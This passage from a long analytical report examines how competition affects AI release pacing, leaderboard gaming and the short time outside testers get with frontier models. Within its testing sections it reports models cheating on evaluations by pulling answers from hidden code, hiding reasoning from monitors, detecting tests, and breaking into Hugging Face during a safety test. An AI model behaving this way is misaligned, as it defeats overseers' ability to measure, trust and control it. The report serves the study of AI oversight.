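One of Arena's rules directly affects release dates. A firm can show a model on Arena before launch and receive a public score, but it must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks of that score and confirm in writing that the released model is identical to the one tested. If it misses the deadline, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The rule prevents a repeat of the Llama 4 affair, but a firm whose testers find a fault in those two weeks must fix it quickly or lose its place.

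Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service had annualized revenue of $100 million. Investors valued Arena at $1.7 billion in January 2026 and $3.1 billion in October, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). AI developers are among the evaluation service's customers, so Arena earns money from firms it ranks.

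Arena has also added a ranking for alignment, which measures whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. If users and journalists follow it, a firm could gain publicity from careful work. A firm could also tune a model for this ranking, as Meta did for the main one.

Rankings based on fixed tests have a similar weakness. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates how much chance inflates the scores of leading models. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix software bugs, the record rose 13 times in 2025, but seven of those gains fell short of the inflation that the paper estimates for the current leaders. A firm can therefore announce a record that might not have held on a different set of questions.

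### DeepSeek's sudden fame

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 without a large advertising budget. The company grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, and few people outside the field had heard of it. It released a free app on 10 January. Ten days later it published R1, an open-weight "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. DeepSeek claimed that R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests, and it charged far less for R1 than OpenAI did for o1. By 27 January the app was the top free app in Apple's American store, and the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value that day.

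Open weights helped DeepSeek get noticed because experts could check its claims on their own computers and other companies could offer R1 to their customers, which spread DeepSeek's name at no cost to the company. DeepSeek stood out more for being cheap and open than for being fast, since OpenAI had released its first reasoning model four months before R1.

Chinese rivals responded within days. ByteDance updated its main model two days after R1 appeared, and Alibaba released Qwen 2.5-Max on 29 January, the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most people in China were at home with their families. Baptista (2025), in *Alibaba releases AI model it claims surpasses DeepSeek-V3*, took the odd date as a sign of the pressure DeepSeek had put on its competitors. Nobody can build such a model in two days, so ByteDance must have had its update nearly ready when R1 appeared. DeepSeek could have affected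 when these firms launched and how long they spent on final checks, but not how fast they had developed the models.

The Hill reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called DeepSeek's R1 impressive and wrote that "we will pull up some releases". This is unusually direct evidence that competition affects release timing, because Altman said publicly that a rival's launch would bring his own firm's launches forward. He did not say which releases he meant. OpenAI launched o3-mini on 31 January, but it had announced in December that the model would arrive around the end of January, so that launch doesn't prove that R1 sped up OpenAI's releases.

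DeepSeek may also have changed what OpenAI released. Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness and that he expected it to keep a smaller lead than before, according to AFP's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He said in the same session that a new open-source strategy was not the firm's highest priority. OpenAI announced plans for an open-weight model two months later. Fortune (2025) quoted a specialist who did not see the plan as a big reaction to DeepSeek but thought OpenAI would lose influence and goodwill if it ignored open-source developers.

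### What small firms lack

Large firms can put a model in front of people who weren't looking for it. Google has its search engine and phones, Tencent has the messaging service WeChat, and ByteDance has its video apps. Large firms can also benefit from a smaller company's fame. After Tencent added DeepSeek's model to its Yuanbao app, the app's daily users increased tenfold, according to Caixin Global (2026). Yuanbao's decline after the 2026 giveaway shows that distribution alone does not retain users, but it does let a large firm try again.

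A small firm can sometimes reach users through a larger company. In July 2025 the AI search company Perplexity arranged for Airtel, an Indian phone company, to offer Airtel's 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity's paid service. A well-known founder can also get a firm noticed before it has a product. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in April 2025, although it had released nothing, because Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, had started it.

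Firms with neither a partner nor a famous founder need a striking result to get noticed, which tempts some to announce one too early. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the small writing-software company HyperWrite, presented Reflection 70B as the best open-weight model in the world. Artificial Analysis tested the published weights and found them weaker than the Meta model Shumer had started from. Within days Reflection was known across the field, mostly for its failure. Shumer apologised within a week and said he had got ahead of himself. His partner in the project later traced part of the score inflation to a bug in the testing code.

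Sudden fame can also bring more users than a small company can serve. Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew wide attention in July 2026 for matching Claude Fable 5 on some web coding tests. Moonshot then ran short of computing power and restricted some consumer services to protect paying customers, according to 杜 and 罗.

Speed probably matters more to small firms. If a rival publishes a better result a week earlier, Google can still put its own model into its search engine, but a start-up may have nothing else that people would write about. Small firms also have fewer staff to test a model, so rushing could make them skip more safety work. The evidence is only a handful of cases, though, and the most successful, DeepSeek's R1, got attention for its price and openness rather than for arriving first.

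### Whether visibility brings money

The 4.5 billion yuan that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu set aside for 2026 holiday promotions is strong evidence that they believe visibility is valuable, but such spending does not show that they are right. The Information noted at the time that China's large technology firms had not yet worked out how to get people to pay for AI. Alibaba has since made revenue from model use one of its main measures of success, which suggests that its managers no longer consider user numbers enough.

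A model can lead sales to developers without leading Arena, the most famous ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dominated OpenRouter's revenue in early 2025, yet The Decoder reported one expert's complaint that Claude 3.5 ranked much lower on Arena than its everyday usefulness deserved. A partial explanation is that programmers have little reason to care which model wins votes for casual conversation. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) finds that Arena's order changes considerably with the type of request.

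*The Trust Paradox* (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists. All eight distrusted leaderboards but used them to narrow down their options, and they relied mainly on colleagues to choose a model. A good rank may therefore get a model considered without determining what people buy. Eight researchers are too few to represent the customers who spend the most.

Evidence about investors is weaker still. OpenAI announced on 31 March 2025 that it was raising up to $40 billion, the same day that Altman reported a million new users in an hour, but newspapers had been reporting on the negotiations since January, before the image generator was released. Funding that follows a launch may reflect the launch, earlier sales or a deal already under way. The simulations in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) do not settle the matter either, because they assume that funders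 respond to test scores.

The case that publicity works is strongest for user numbers. Qwen had almost three times as many users in June as before its campaign, even after most of those who joined in February had left. Alibaba now has to persuade its users to pay.

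## Release dates: whether launches are getting closer together

If competition for visibility makes AI firms launch sooner, the gaps between releases should have shrunk as more firms began competing, and for the industry as a whole they have. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) dates 67 releases of flagship language models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot between March 2023 and mid-July 2026. Counting all seven firms together, the average time from one release to the next fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026.

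### Gaps at individual firms

The average gap between launches across the industry can fall without any firm speeding up, because it falls whenever a new firm joins. Seven firms that each launch every two months will together launch about every nine days. The gaps between launches at individual firms are better evidence of whether firms are releasing models faster.

By Segreto's count, Anthropic's average gap between releases was 116 days in 2024, 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, while OpenAI's was 103, 52 and 35. From 2024 to 2026, the gap shrank by a factor of 3.6 for the whole industry, 4 for Anthropic and almost 3 for OpenAI. New entrants explain why some firm launches a model every week or so, but not why Anthropic and OpenAI each launch about three or four times as often as they did in 2024. The 2024 averages are based on only three or four releases per firm, so a single delayed launch could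 have changed them by weeks.

*Plotting AI model release cadence*, which tracks major frontier releases by five firms from early 2023 to mid-2026, finds that Anthropic and OpenAI were accelerating but Google, Meta and DeepSeek were not. According to Segreto, the gap between Google's releases widened in 2026.

This pattern fits the visibility argument fairly well, since OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on public attention than Google and Meta do. But it also fits the theory that OpenAI and Anthropic have automated more of their research.

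### What counts as a release

*Plotting AI model release cadence* counts 11 OpenAI releases by mid-2026. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), which uses a public tracker of ten firms' models, counts 63 by 1 September. The tracker includes small, cheap and updated versions, which presumably account for most of the difference.

Tunguz used a third source, Artificial Analysis's model catalogue, and found no upward trend in the major firms' monthly releases since November 2025. This is compatible with Segreto's figures if most of the acceleration had happened by then, because Segreto's 2025 average includes the slower months at the start of the year.

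| Count | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Segreto | 67 flagship models, seven firms | one every 38 days in 2023, every 8 in 2026 |
| Keenable | 223 models of all sizes, ten firms | from one every 17 days to one every 4 in two years |
| *Plotting AI model release cadence* | 44 major models, five firms | two firms faster, three not |
| Tunguz | major firms' models since November 2025 | no change in the rate |
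| Keenable, record-setters only | models that set a new best score | one every 147 days at the end of 2024, every 16 a year later, every 28 by July 2026 |

The last row, which averages the latest five gaps, is the closest of these to a count of real advances, and it shows releases slowing during 2026. The Decoder reports a similar measure from Epoch AI, an index that combines many tests into one score. The leader on that index has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, and the median leader stayed in first place for about seven weeks.

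Even people who count only important models can disagree about which ones qualify. Segreto wrote in July 2026 that Meta had not released a frontier language model since Llama 4, fifteen months earlier. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), published the same month, lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 as one of the four.

A model's release date can also be uncertain. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in late October 2026, two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, but Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *AI #192* that nobody could use it yet. NerdHeadz's *This Week in AI* (2026) lists Carbon as shipping in mid-November, in the same week as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The gap between the two Gemini models was therefore two weeks by announcement and about a month by availability. A firm competing for attention has a reason to prefer the earlier date.

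### Two crowded weeks in September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Tuesday 1 September 2026. On Wednesday, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. IT之家 relayed a CNBC report on how executives and customers saw that week.

OpenAI's Sam Altman told CNBC that all the firms were updating their models faster, and that the timing was partly due to everyone being back from their summer holidays. Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at the University of Notre Dame's business school, thought the timing was no coincidence, because developers are competing for a share of customers' budgets and want to show that they innovate at least as fast as their rivals.

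Noah Faro, who leads technology at the financial start-up Farsight, said firms might learn of each other's plans by watching how much computing capacity is free at the few suppliers they share, or through gossip, which travels quickly in the industry. He also said that most of the week's releases, apart from Astra, were upgrades to existing models.

At launch, OpenAI gave Astra only to a small group of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and developers within days, The Rundown AI reported. OpenAI thus made headlines in the same week as Anthropic without having to serve everyone at once.

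Anthropic and OpenAI launched models within hours of each other on 22 September. *What AI slowdown?* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna as cheaper models rather than major steps in capability. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 cost about 40 per cent less to run than Opus 5, which it had released in July. OpenAI priced its new models at half what it was charging for GPT-5.6 under a promotion. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, called it a price war.

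These were the firms' first launches since their chief executives had called earlier that month for slower development of the most advanced models. Within days, Anthropic also released Sonnet 5.5 (28 September) and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol (29 September), according to Last Week in AI (2026). OpenAI had launched that model's predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, a week earlier.

### Model fatigue

Customers have trouble keeping up. Zhen Lu, chief executive of the cloud company Runpod, told CNBC that "model fatigue" had become a real problem and that companies in the current market had to keep making noise. Suresh Vasudevan, who runs the start-up Clockwork Systems, said that if his company wanted to compare ten models for a task, it might test only five, because testing uses scarce computing power.

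Adopting a model takes longer still. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47 per cent of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system during the past year. Of that group, 70 per cent said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, 36 per cent said it took more than a month, and only 13 per cent found it almost effortless. At Anthropic's 2026 pace, a company that needs more than a month to adopt a new Claude model will often finish after the next one is released.

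When launches are close together, each one attracts fewer of the customers who are slow to switch, which makes visibility less valuable. But visibility becomes more valuable if a buyer tests only five models out of ten, because a firm must be well enough known to be among the five, and another launch is one way to stay known.

### When it pays to release

Zhang and colleagues, who used OpenRouter sales records to measure how fast models lose customers, also built a mathematical model of when firms release new versions. In it, a firm's research improves steadily, but customers benefit only when the firm releases a new version. Each release has a fixed cost, F, which covers evaluation, safety work and preparing to serve the model. A firm that waits longer can offer a larger improvement for the same fixed cost.

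The authors begin with one firm whose rivals stand still. It should release when

g G′(Δ) = r [G(Δ) − rF]

Here Δ is the improvement saved up since the last release, and G(Δ) is the extra yearly profit that releasing it would bring. G′ is the slope of that profit curve, g is the speed of research and r is the interest rate. The left side is how fast the prospective profit grows while the firm waits, and the right side is the interest the firm loses by delaying the net gain. The firm should wait as long as the left side is larger. A higher release cost makes it wait longer.

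Small improvements are hardly worth releasing, because market share grows more than proportionally with a firm's lead in capability. Under the authors' demand estimates, a firm with 27 per cent of the market would rise to about 33 per cent if it pulled 0.1 standard deviations ahead, and to 46 per cent if it pulled 0.3 ahead. Once a firm holds more than half the market, each further improvement adds less.

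Taken literally, the formula implies that a firm should wait about 20 months, with the same estimates, research progress of 1.03 standard deviations a year and an interest rate of 10 per cent. That is far too long, because the formula assumes the release is the firm's last and leaves out the customers it would lose to advancing rivals in the meantime.

The paper's second version is a game that removes both assumptions. Two equal firms decide each month whether to release. A firm that releases pays the cost and catches up with the latest research, while a firm that waits falls another month behind. The authors search for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither firm could do better by changing its own strategy. They compare the result with a cartel, in which the firms maximise their joint profit, and with a planner who also counts customers' gains.

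| Cost of a release, as a share of annual market revenue | Competing firms | Cartel | Planner | Planner, if buyers care more about price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.6% | 4 | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.8% | 4 | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4 | 3 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4 | 2.4 |

The figures are releases per firm per year. At costs between 1 and 3 per cent, the game has no equilibrium of this kind, because each time one firm switches to its best reply, the other firm's best reply changes.

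The two firms never release in the same month. At a cost of 0.6 per cent, each launches about two months after the other, and they take turns in the lead. Taking turns can raise a firm's average market share. According to the demand estimates, a firm that is 0.3 standard deviations ahead half the time and 0.3 behind the other half averages about 30 per cent of the market (46 per cent when ahead and 14 per cent when behind), compared with 27 per cent if it always stays level.

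The model estimates how much competition speeds up releases by comparing competing firms with a cartel. The estimated effect is fairly small. At a cost of 0.6 per cent, competition shortens the gap between each firm's releases from four months to three. The largest effect in the table is an increase from four releases a year to six.

The planner's preference for twelve releases is less informative than it looks. Firms decide once a month, so twelve is the most the game allows. At costs of 0.6 and 0.8 per cent, the number halves if buyers respond more strongly to price. The planner's choice also doesn't account for any harm a badly tested model might cause.

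In the game, safety work is only part of the fixed cost of a release, which firms cannot choose to reduce, and testing takes no time. The table still gives some idea of how tempting it could be to cut tests. If the cost of a release fell from 0.6 to 0.4 per cent for both firms, they would launch six times a year instead of four, whether the savings came from better tools or fewer tests.

### Whether firms react to each other's launches

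Anthropic's eight frontier releases on OpenRouter came a median of one week after the latest rival release. Rivals made 22 such releases in the same 116 weeks, or one every 5.3 weeks. If firms ignored each other and rivals released at random times, the median gap would be about 3.7 weeks (5.3 × ln 2).

One week is much shorter, but eight releases is a very small sample. A median of one week means that at least four of the eight came within a week of a rival's launch. The probability of that happening by chance is under 4 per cent if the gaps were measured in days. If they were measured in calendar weeks, "one week" could mean anything up to 13 days, and the probability rises to about 22 per cent. The figure suggests that Anthropic times some launches to follow its rivals, but it is far from proof.

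It also fits poorly with the game, in which firms keep their launches at least a month apart. This is partly because a game with two firms and monthly decisions cannot produce a gap of one week. The game also leaves out attention. A firm that launches just after a rival can share the rival's press coverage and reach its own customers before they switch. The authors estimate that buyers make only about 12 per cent of their eventual shift to a new model in the first week.

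Runs of launches can look more deliberate than they are. In July 2026, SpaceXAI, OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot all launched models within eight days. Segreto's count averages one release every eight days, and at that rate random timing would produce such a run a few times a year. The first week of September had four launches in three days, counting lesser models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash. On Keenable's wider count, which includes such models, random timing would also produce a run like that a few times a year.

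The paired launches of 22 September are somewhat harder to attribute to chance. If OpenAI and Anthropic picked working days at random, with their average 2026 gaps between launches, they would launch on the same day about once every two years. Abbasi may be right that the firms time their launches against each other, but the dates alone don't establish it. They are even weaker evidence of whether either firm hurried, because a firm that reacts within hours must already have had its model ready.

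### Other reasons for faster releases

Holidays and conferences can explain some of the bunching. Altman's remark about the summer has some support from earlier years. *The furious pace of AI model releases underscores AI's rapid progress* (Lazzaro, 2024) described several companies releasing models within a few days in late September 2024. However, a shared calendar cannot explain the long-term trend, because the seasons were the same in 2023.

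Governments also influence release dates. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, after a preview limited to trusted partners at the US government's request so that officials could assess the model. The public launch came a day after SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, but that timing was partly the result of the government's review, which had nothing to do with SpaceXAI.

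Smaller upgrades probably account for much of the trend. Segreto argues that firms stopped saving everything for an annual flagship and began releasing partial improvements, a change they can make only once. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a firm that keeps pace with the best models improves by about 4 points per launch if it launches every 103 days, as OpenAI did in 2024, and by 1.3 points if it launches every 35 days. The 1.3-point gain is smaller than the uncertainty in a typical score. OpenAI's o3, for example, scores 147, with a 90 per cent range from 145.3 to 148.5.

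Firms could always have released their progress in smaller steps, and competition may be why they started, whether to stay in the news or to answer a rival. Smaller steps do not necessarily mean that any model was rushed, but a firm that splits a year's progress into ten releases instead of three gives its testers ten models to check.

AI may also be speeding up AI research. In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who writes about AI, argued that even limited self-improvement should make firms ship models and products faster, and that this appeared to be happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. The counts in *Plotting AI model release cadence* match his account of which firms sped up, but they don't establish the cause. The two firms are also each other's closest rivals, and both are preparing to go public.

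A better test is whether capability is improving faster, since automated research should produce better models as well as more of them. The evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's index has risen at a constant rate, but METR found in November 2026 that the length of software task a model can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly twice the pace that Segreto cites. By METR's measure, at least, firms have more progress to release than they used to.

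Market growth could also shorten the gaps between releases. In the release game, how often firms launch depends on the cost of a launch relative to the market's revenue. If revenue grew almost sevenfold while the cost in dollars stayed the same, that ratio would fall from 4 per cent to 0.6 per cent, and each firm would go from one release every eight months to one every three months. Launch costs have probably risen as models have grown, which would weaken the effect. But firms could still launch more often because each launch now earns more, even if they faced no more rivals than before.

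## Testimony: what testers, employees and experts report

Testers and employees know more about how much testing each model received than release dates can show, and some of them have described it to journalists or in their own reports.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before launching it in 2023. Testers of newer models sometimes had less than a week, which one current tester called "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Another person, who had tested GPT-4, said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's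 *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. A test of a few days using the methods of 2022 would probably have missed them.

The sources also said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. This is direct testimony that competition brought releases forward and that testing suffered. But the sources are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether any of them took part in setting launch dates. Any who only tested the models would know how little time they had, but may only be guessing at the reason.

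Some complaints were about the quality of the tests. OpenAI had promised to train special versions of its models to measure how much they could help someone make a biological weapon. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI also ran tests on unfinished snapshots of its models, or "checkpoints", which a former technical employee called bad practice.

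OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In The Decoder's account, OpenAI did not deny that the tests had become shorter.

Six months is a poor baseline, however, because it is the longest test on record, and the tests of a few days set against it are among the shortest. It comes from GPT-4, which was a large step up from earlier models and was tested while OpenAI was still learning how to check for dangerous abilities. Short tests also happened before 2025. METR had o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, for six days in September 2024, according to miclchen's list of testing times. At least one tester had more than a few days with o3, the model at the centre of the newspaper's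 report. METR's work on it took 15 days by OpenAI's count and three weeks by METR's own.

### How long outside testers had

Testers' statements are more useful than anonymous complaints because they name the models and give dates or durations. Most of the figures below come from miclchen, who had an AI model search public documents and spot-checked the results. The list covers only models with published figures, so it may not be typical of the industry.

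| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | about a week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
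| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The time METR had with a model grew from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5. The British government's institute had about a week with each of two Claude models in late 2025, but only three working days with the next one on the list.

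Most of these testing periods are much shorter than existing guidelines recommend. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most serious risks. Only METR's access to GPT-5 may have lasted that long, since it began exactly four weeks before the launch. Firms would find the European figure hard to meet at the current pace. Twenty working days is 28 calendar days, and Anthropic released a model every 29 days on average in the first half of 2026. Its outside testers would have had to start on a new model almost as soon as they finished the last.

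A lack of time can prevent a test altogether. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February.

Broader reviews also find that access is short. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that outside testers still get days rather than weeks, although some recent tests have lasted longer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that testers have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch.

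METR may also be testing fewer models. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine evaluations for 2025 and two for 2026 (GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5), although OpenAI and Anthropic released models more often in 2026. The drop is partly METR's own choice, because it also carried out two broader risk assessments in 2026.

### Access, cost and goodwill

In July 2026 testers made complaints similar to those in the Financial Times, but about the whole industry. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some said they were getting far less time before a release than they used to, sometimes days instead of weeks. Testers often share a single connection to the model, and the firm limits how many requests it accepts, so they can run out of requests before the testing period ends.

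Testing is also becoming more expensive because harder tests use more computing power. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a tougher version of a well-known hacking test that would use serious, unpublished software flaws. His team would have to buy information about each flaw for $50,000 to $100,000, bidding against foreign governments.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed most of these problems, including short tests and limited access, on outside testing being voluntary. Firms choose whether to let testers in, so testers have to "stay on their good side". His explanation differs from the one in the Financial Times. Competition may give a firm a reason to hurry, but the firm can shorten outside tests only because testers have no right to more time.

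The same dependence affects what testers say in public. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max says that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR understood that they were checking for confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. METR accepts no payment for these evaluations, but it depends on firms for access to their models and free use of them. Testers who rely on a firm have a reason to complain anonymously or not at all, so the public record may understate how often they run short of time.

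### When a short test is enough

A two-week test can be adequate for a model that differs little from the one before. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how such a test runs and how it can go wrong. METR received an early version on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR that the second version was final, but a day later it warned that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November.

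METR still collected most of its results after the warning, because its tests are largely automatic. An AI monitor checked 385 test runs for cheating and flagged 27, and staff confirmed 14 by hand. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR concluded that the model was a small, low-risk improvement.

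METR could reach that conclusion quickly because it limited the question. It did not examine whether the model would misbehave or help people build weapons. It also relied on written assurances from OpenAI that it had not verified, including one that training had not pushed the model to hide its reasoning. Charnock and colleagues propose matching the depth of testing to the size of the change, with basic access for minor updates and much fuller access for large jumps in ability. They point out that longer tests let evaluators design methods for a particular model, fix mistakes and repeat experiments, but take up the developer's staff time and can disrupt its release schedule.

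When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the main problem was that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting the expected answer from hidden code. More days of testing would not have solved this. METR (2026) estimated that Sol could handle tasks of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, but considered neither number reliable. METR took it as a good sign that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving during internal use. But it argued that no ordinary test before release can establish whether later models have simply become better at avoiding detection, because that would require deep access to the firm's internal systems. Most outside testers still lack such access, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

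The time outsiders get is also only part of the total testing time. OpenAI said that before previewing GPT-5.6 it spent several weeks searching its safeguards for weaknesses and strengthening them. A firm can therefore test a model for much longer than any outsider does, but the public has to rely on the firm's own account of how well it did so.

Problems inside a firm can weaken tests even when there is enough time. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who work in or close to red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its faults. They attribute many of the obstacles to organisational resistance and inertia, and find that some harms to vulnerable users stay invisible until after release. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience in red teaming, and only some worked inside technology companies, so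 the study is weak evidence about the firms that build the leading models.

### Employees who want models held back

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two firms. They said that by late 2026 many employees no longer believed their firm could safely release its strongest internal models. Some employees thought researchers would find a solution, while others wanted the firms to stop training new models.

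In Mills' account, these employees point to technical problems, such as models that learn to cheat for rewards or hide their reasoning from monitors, and fear that executives will choose profits over safety. They do not directly blame competition. Competition can strengthen the temptation to put profits first, but a firm without rivals would also lose money by keeping a finished product off the market.

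Their account also shows that Anthropic and OpenAI are holding back models much stronger than the ones they sell, because they have struggled to make them safe enough to release. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down even when doing so was costly, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. If competition for visibility always determined when the two firms released models, they would presumably have released these already.

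Holding a model back does not remove the danger, since the firm's own staff still use it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argued after the incident that release was no longer the most important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. In September, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said that models inside AI firms had not necessarily been through much safety testing, and that published tests might not reflect how the firms used them (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). On this view, a later launch does little good if the firm uses an untested model internally for longer.

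Senior staff have expressed similar concerns under their own names. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote the same month that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. These statements carry more weight than anonymous ones because the speakers are answerable for them and their employers profit from speed. Pachocki's appeal to the whole industry suggests he thinks it would be difficult for one firm to slow down alone. However, both men were talking about how fast AI improves, not how many days a finished model spends in testing.

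### A survey of 272 experts

Journalists choose whom to quote, and people with complaints are more likely to talk to them. A structured survey avoids the first problem and partly avoids the second. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI using the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. After each round, they see everyone's answers and reasons without names and can change their own answers. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and repetition clears up disagreements that come only from misreading a question. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

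One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", which the study defined as AI developers or states racing to develop and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage, increasing the risk that they release unsafe and error-prone systems. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), for example more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. An expert who gave the five levels 5, 12, 30, 36 and 17 points would have an average of 3.48.

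The panel's average for competitive dynamics was 3.49, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics at 16.6 per cent if firms and governments carried on as before, and at 7 per cent if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

The figure for competitive dynamics fell by more than half, a large drop compared with the other top risks. Dangerous capabilities started higher, at 21.5 per cent, but fell by less than half, to 12 per cent. Saeri and colleagues caution that a risk may fall further simply because it started higher, but that cannot explain this difference. The experts may well think that rules can restrain a race more easily than they can make a powerful model harmless. The comparison is not exact, because different experts rated different risks.

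The study is weak evidence on whether competition shortens testing. The definition already states that racing makes unsafe releases more likely, so the experts were rating how bad the results would be. The definition also covers races between countries, which have little to do with publicity for a new chatbot.

The experts' average ratings clustered around the middle of the scale, but they differed sharply on how likely a catastrophe was, and disagreed most about extreme outcomes. When all of them, whatever their speciality, picked the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics did not make the top five. Only people who claimed expertise in a risk had rated its severity, and specialists may take their own subject more seriously than others do. Some of the experts had put themselves forward for the study, and 79 per cent were from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues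 add that experts in a field often give higher probabilities to extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasting.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is more cautious about competition than the Delphi panel, which put a number on the danger. The report finds that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of managing risks, but it does not estimate how strong that pressure is or how often firms give in to it.

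The report also says it is uncertain how well safety measures work in practice. It warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use, and that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. If so, a firm might learn little from two more weeks of the same tests, and could learn much more by spending that time developing better ones.

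## Company safety rules and what they say about rivals

Several AI firms say in their safety frameworks what they may do if a rival is less careful. Testers and journalists often have to guess why a firm hurried a release, but a framework contains the firm's own account of when competition could change its safeguards, although it doesn't show how often that happens.

### OpenAI's clause

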